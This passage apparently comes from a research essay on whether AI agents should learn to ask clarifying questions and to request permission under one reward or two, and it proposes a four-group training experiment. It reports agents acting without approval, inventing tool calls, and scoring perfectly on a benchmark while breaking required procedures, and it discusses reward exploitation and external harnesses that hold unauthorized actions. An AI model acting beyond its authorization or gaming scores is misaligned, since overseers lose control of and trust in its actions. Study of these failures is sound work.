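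More asking doesn't reliably help with missing facts either. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, hid about 40% of the sentences in a simulated user's replies from the agent. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but it raised the success rate of an untrained model by only 1.9 points and lowered that of a trained one by 1.2 points. One request at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time something was hidden.

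### A shared skill of stopping could help both

Both kinds of asking may depend on the same skill, in which case learning one could help with the other. An agent has to notice that something is missing and then stop, even though the next tool call is ready. Qwen3-8B usually noticed but often failed to stop. When it proposed in its reasoning to ask or do something else first, it called the tool anyway 17.4% of the time before training and 4.5% after.

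Pochampally found a similar gap in permission requests, with every model asking for permission less often when it acted than when it judged a proposed action. If both gaps have the same cause, an agent that learns to stop and ask for a missing phone number might also stop and ask for a missing approval.

Other evidence suggests that restraint isn't a single skill. Lu and colleagues also trained models on their five states using only the first part of the reward. On one benchmark, all three sizes of Qwen3 became better at choosing between calling a tool, asking and declining. On another, all three became slightly more likely to invent a tool call when no tool existed, even though the training included cases with no suitable tool. For the 8B model, the rate rose from 59.8% to 62.2%.

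Agents that often ask users to confirm an action can still rarely ask what users want. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. When the user wanted to review an action first, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. On tasks that called for finding information, where users were most likely to leave a requirement unsaid, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. The comparison is uneven because only the user who asks for a review has told the agent when to stop.

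Learning one kind of asking probably helps an agent learn to stop before acting more than it helps the agent recognize when the other kind is needed. A missing value often leaves an empty field in the tool call. Missing authorization doesn't show up in the call, so the agent has to compare the action with what the user and the company have allowed. Training on information questions gives it no practice at that comparison.

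### An experiment that could settle it

A fairly small experiment could separate these effects. It would train copies of one model in four ways:

1. On tasks that lack only facts.
2. On tasks that lack only authorization.
3. On both, with one reward: the task score, minus a cost per question and a penalty for unauthorized action.
4. On both, with two rewards: the same formula plus separate credit for good information questions and good permission requests.

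The first two groups would also use the single reward. The penalty for unauthorized action must be included throughout, or the single reward would fail for a reason its defenders have already conceded. The untrained model would be the baseline. So that less practice alone can't explain a difference in results, each mixed group should get as many information tasks as the first group and as many permission tasks as the second. Ordinary tasks would bring the first two groups up to the same total.

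StateAlign's method could generate much of the data. A sixth state would keep the facts and tools the same but add a written rule requiring approval, and the state paired with it would contain a valid approval. The simulated user would have to answer permission requests properly, refuse some of them, and answer vague questions such as "Shall I proceed?" with a yes that authorizes nothing specific.

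Every group should also start from the same few examples of both kinds of asking. Bao and colleagues found that rewards for recovering lost information came too rarely to change their agents' behavior. They later had more success when they first trained the model on 33 of its own conversations. Without such examples, an agent might fail to learn permission requests only because it never tried one.

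The test would use new scenarios, each in four versions.

| Version | Right move | Under-asking | Over-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | Act | None possible | Any question |
| Only a fact missing | Information question | Acting on a guess | Permission request |
| Only authorization missing | Permission request | Acting without approval | Information question |
| Both missing | Information question, then permission request | Skipping either | Any further question |

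Comparing the first version with the second isolates information questions, and comparing the first with the third isolates permission requests. The fourth version would identify mixed questions and agents that treat an answer as approval. DelegationBench can't provide this test as it stands, because its matched pairs vary the grounds for permission and don't include its missing-fact cases.

The agents would have to do the tasks with tools, not just judge proposed actions. The scoring would also need the log of tool calls, because an agent can get a perfect final score despite breaking required procedures. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had perfect scores on τ²-bench and found that 48 had broken at least one required procedure. Many of those violations were trivial, such as sending text and a tool call together, but the final score would not have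 revealed a missing confirmation either.

The test would also need about 300 scenarios per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in under-asking from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance threshold. That is ten times as many as Trinh and colleagues held out for testing in each domain. Each group would also need several training runs, because results can vary between runs of the same set-up. Bao and colleagues saw success rates differ by 6.1 points among three such runs.

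### Which result would favor which position

The case for one reward would be strong if the third group matched the fourth on all four error rates, which measure asking too little and asking too much, for information and for permission. It would be stronger still if training only on questions about facts also reduced unauthorized actions, because that would suggest that both kinds of asking rely on a shared skill. Rewarding them separately would then require more labels and create more ways to exploit the reward, with no benefit.

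Separate rewards would look better if, under a single reward, agents improved at one kind of asking but got worse at the other. For example, under-asking for information might fall from 30% to 10% in the third group while under-asking for permission rose from 30% to 45%, and the fourth group might bring both down to 10%. The opposite pattern would also count, with permission training making agents repeatedly ask "Shall I proceed?" on tasks that lacked only a fact. If the fourth group simply asked more questions of both kinds, its lower rate of under-asking would not support separate rewards.

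The experimenters would test the third position by running every agent again with a harness that holds unauthorized actions, and by changing some of the rules after training, for instance to require approval for archiving. Checking permission outside the model would be the better choice if even the fourth group kept acting without approval under the new rules and the agent trained only on facts completed as many tasks with the harness.

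Bad transfer would also cause problems under that position. If training on facts made an agent attempt more unauthorized deletions, the harness would still hold them, but each one would require another prompt to the developer or another decision by a classifier that is sometimes wrong. Studies should therefore report the number of held actions as well as the number that got through.
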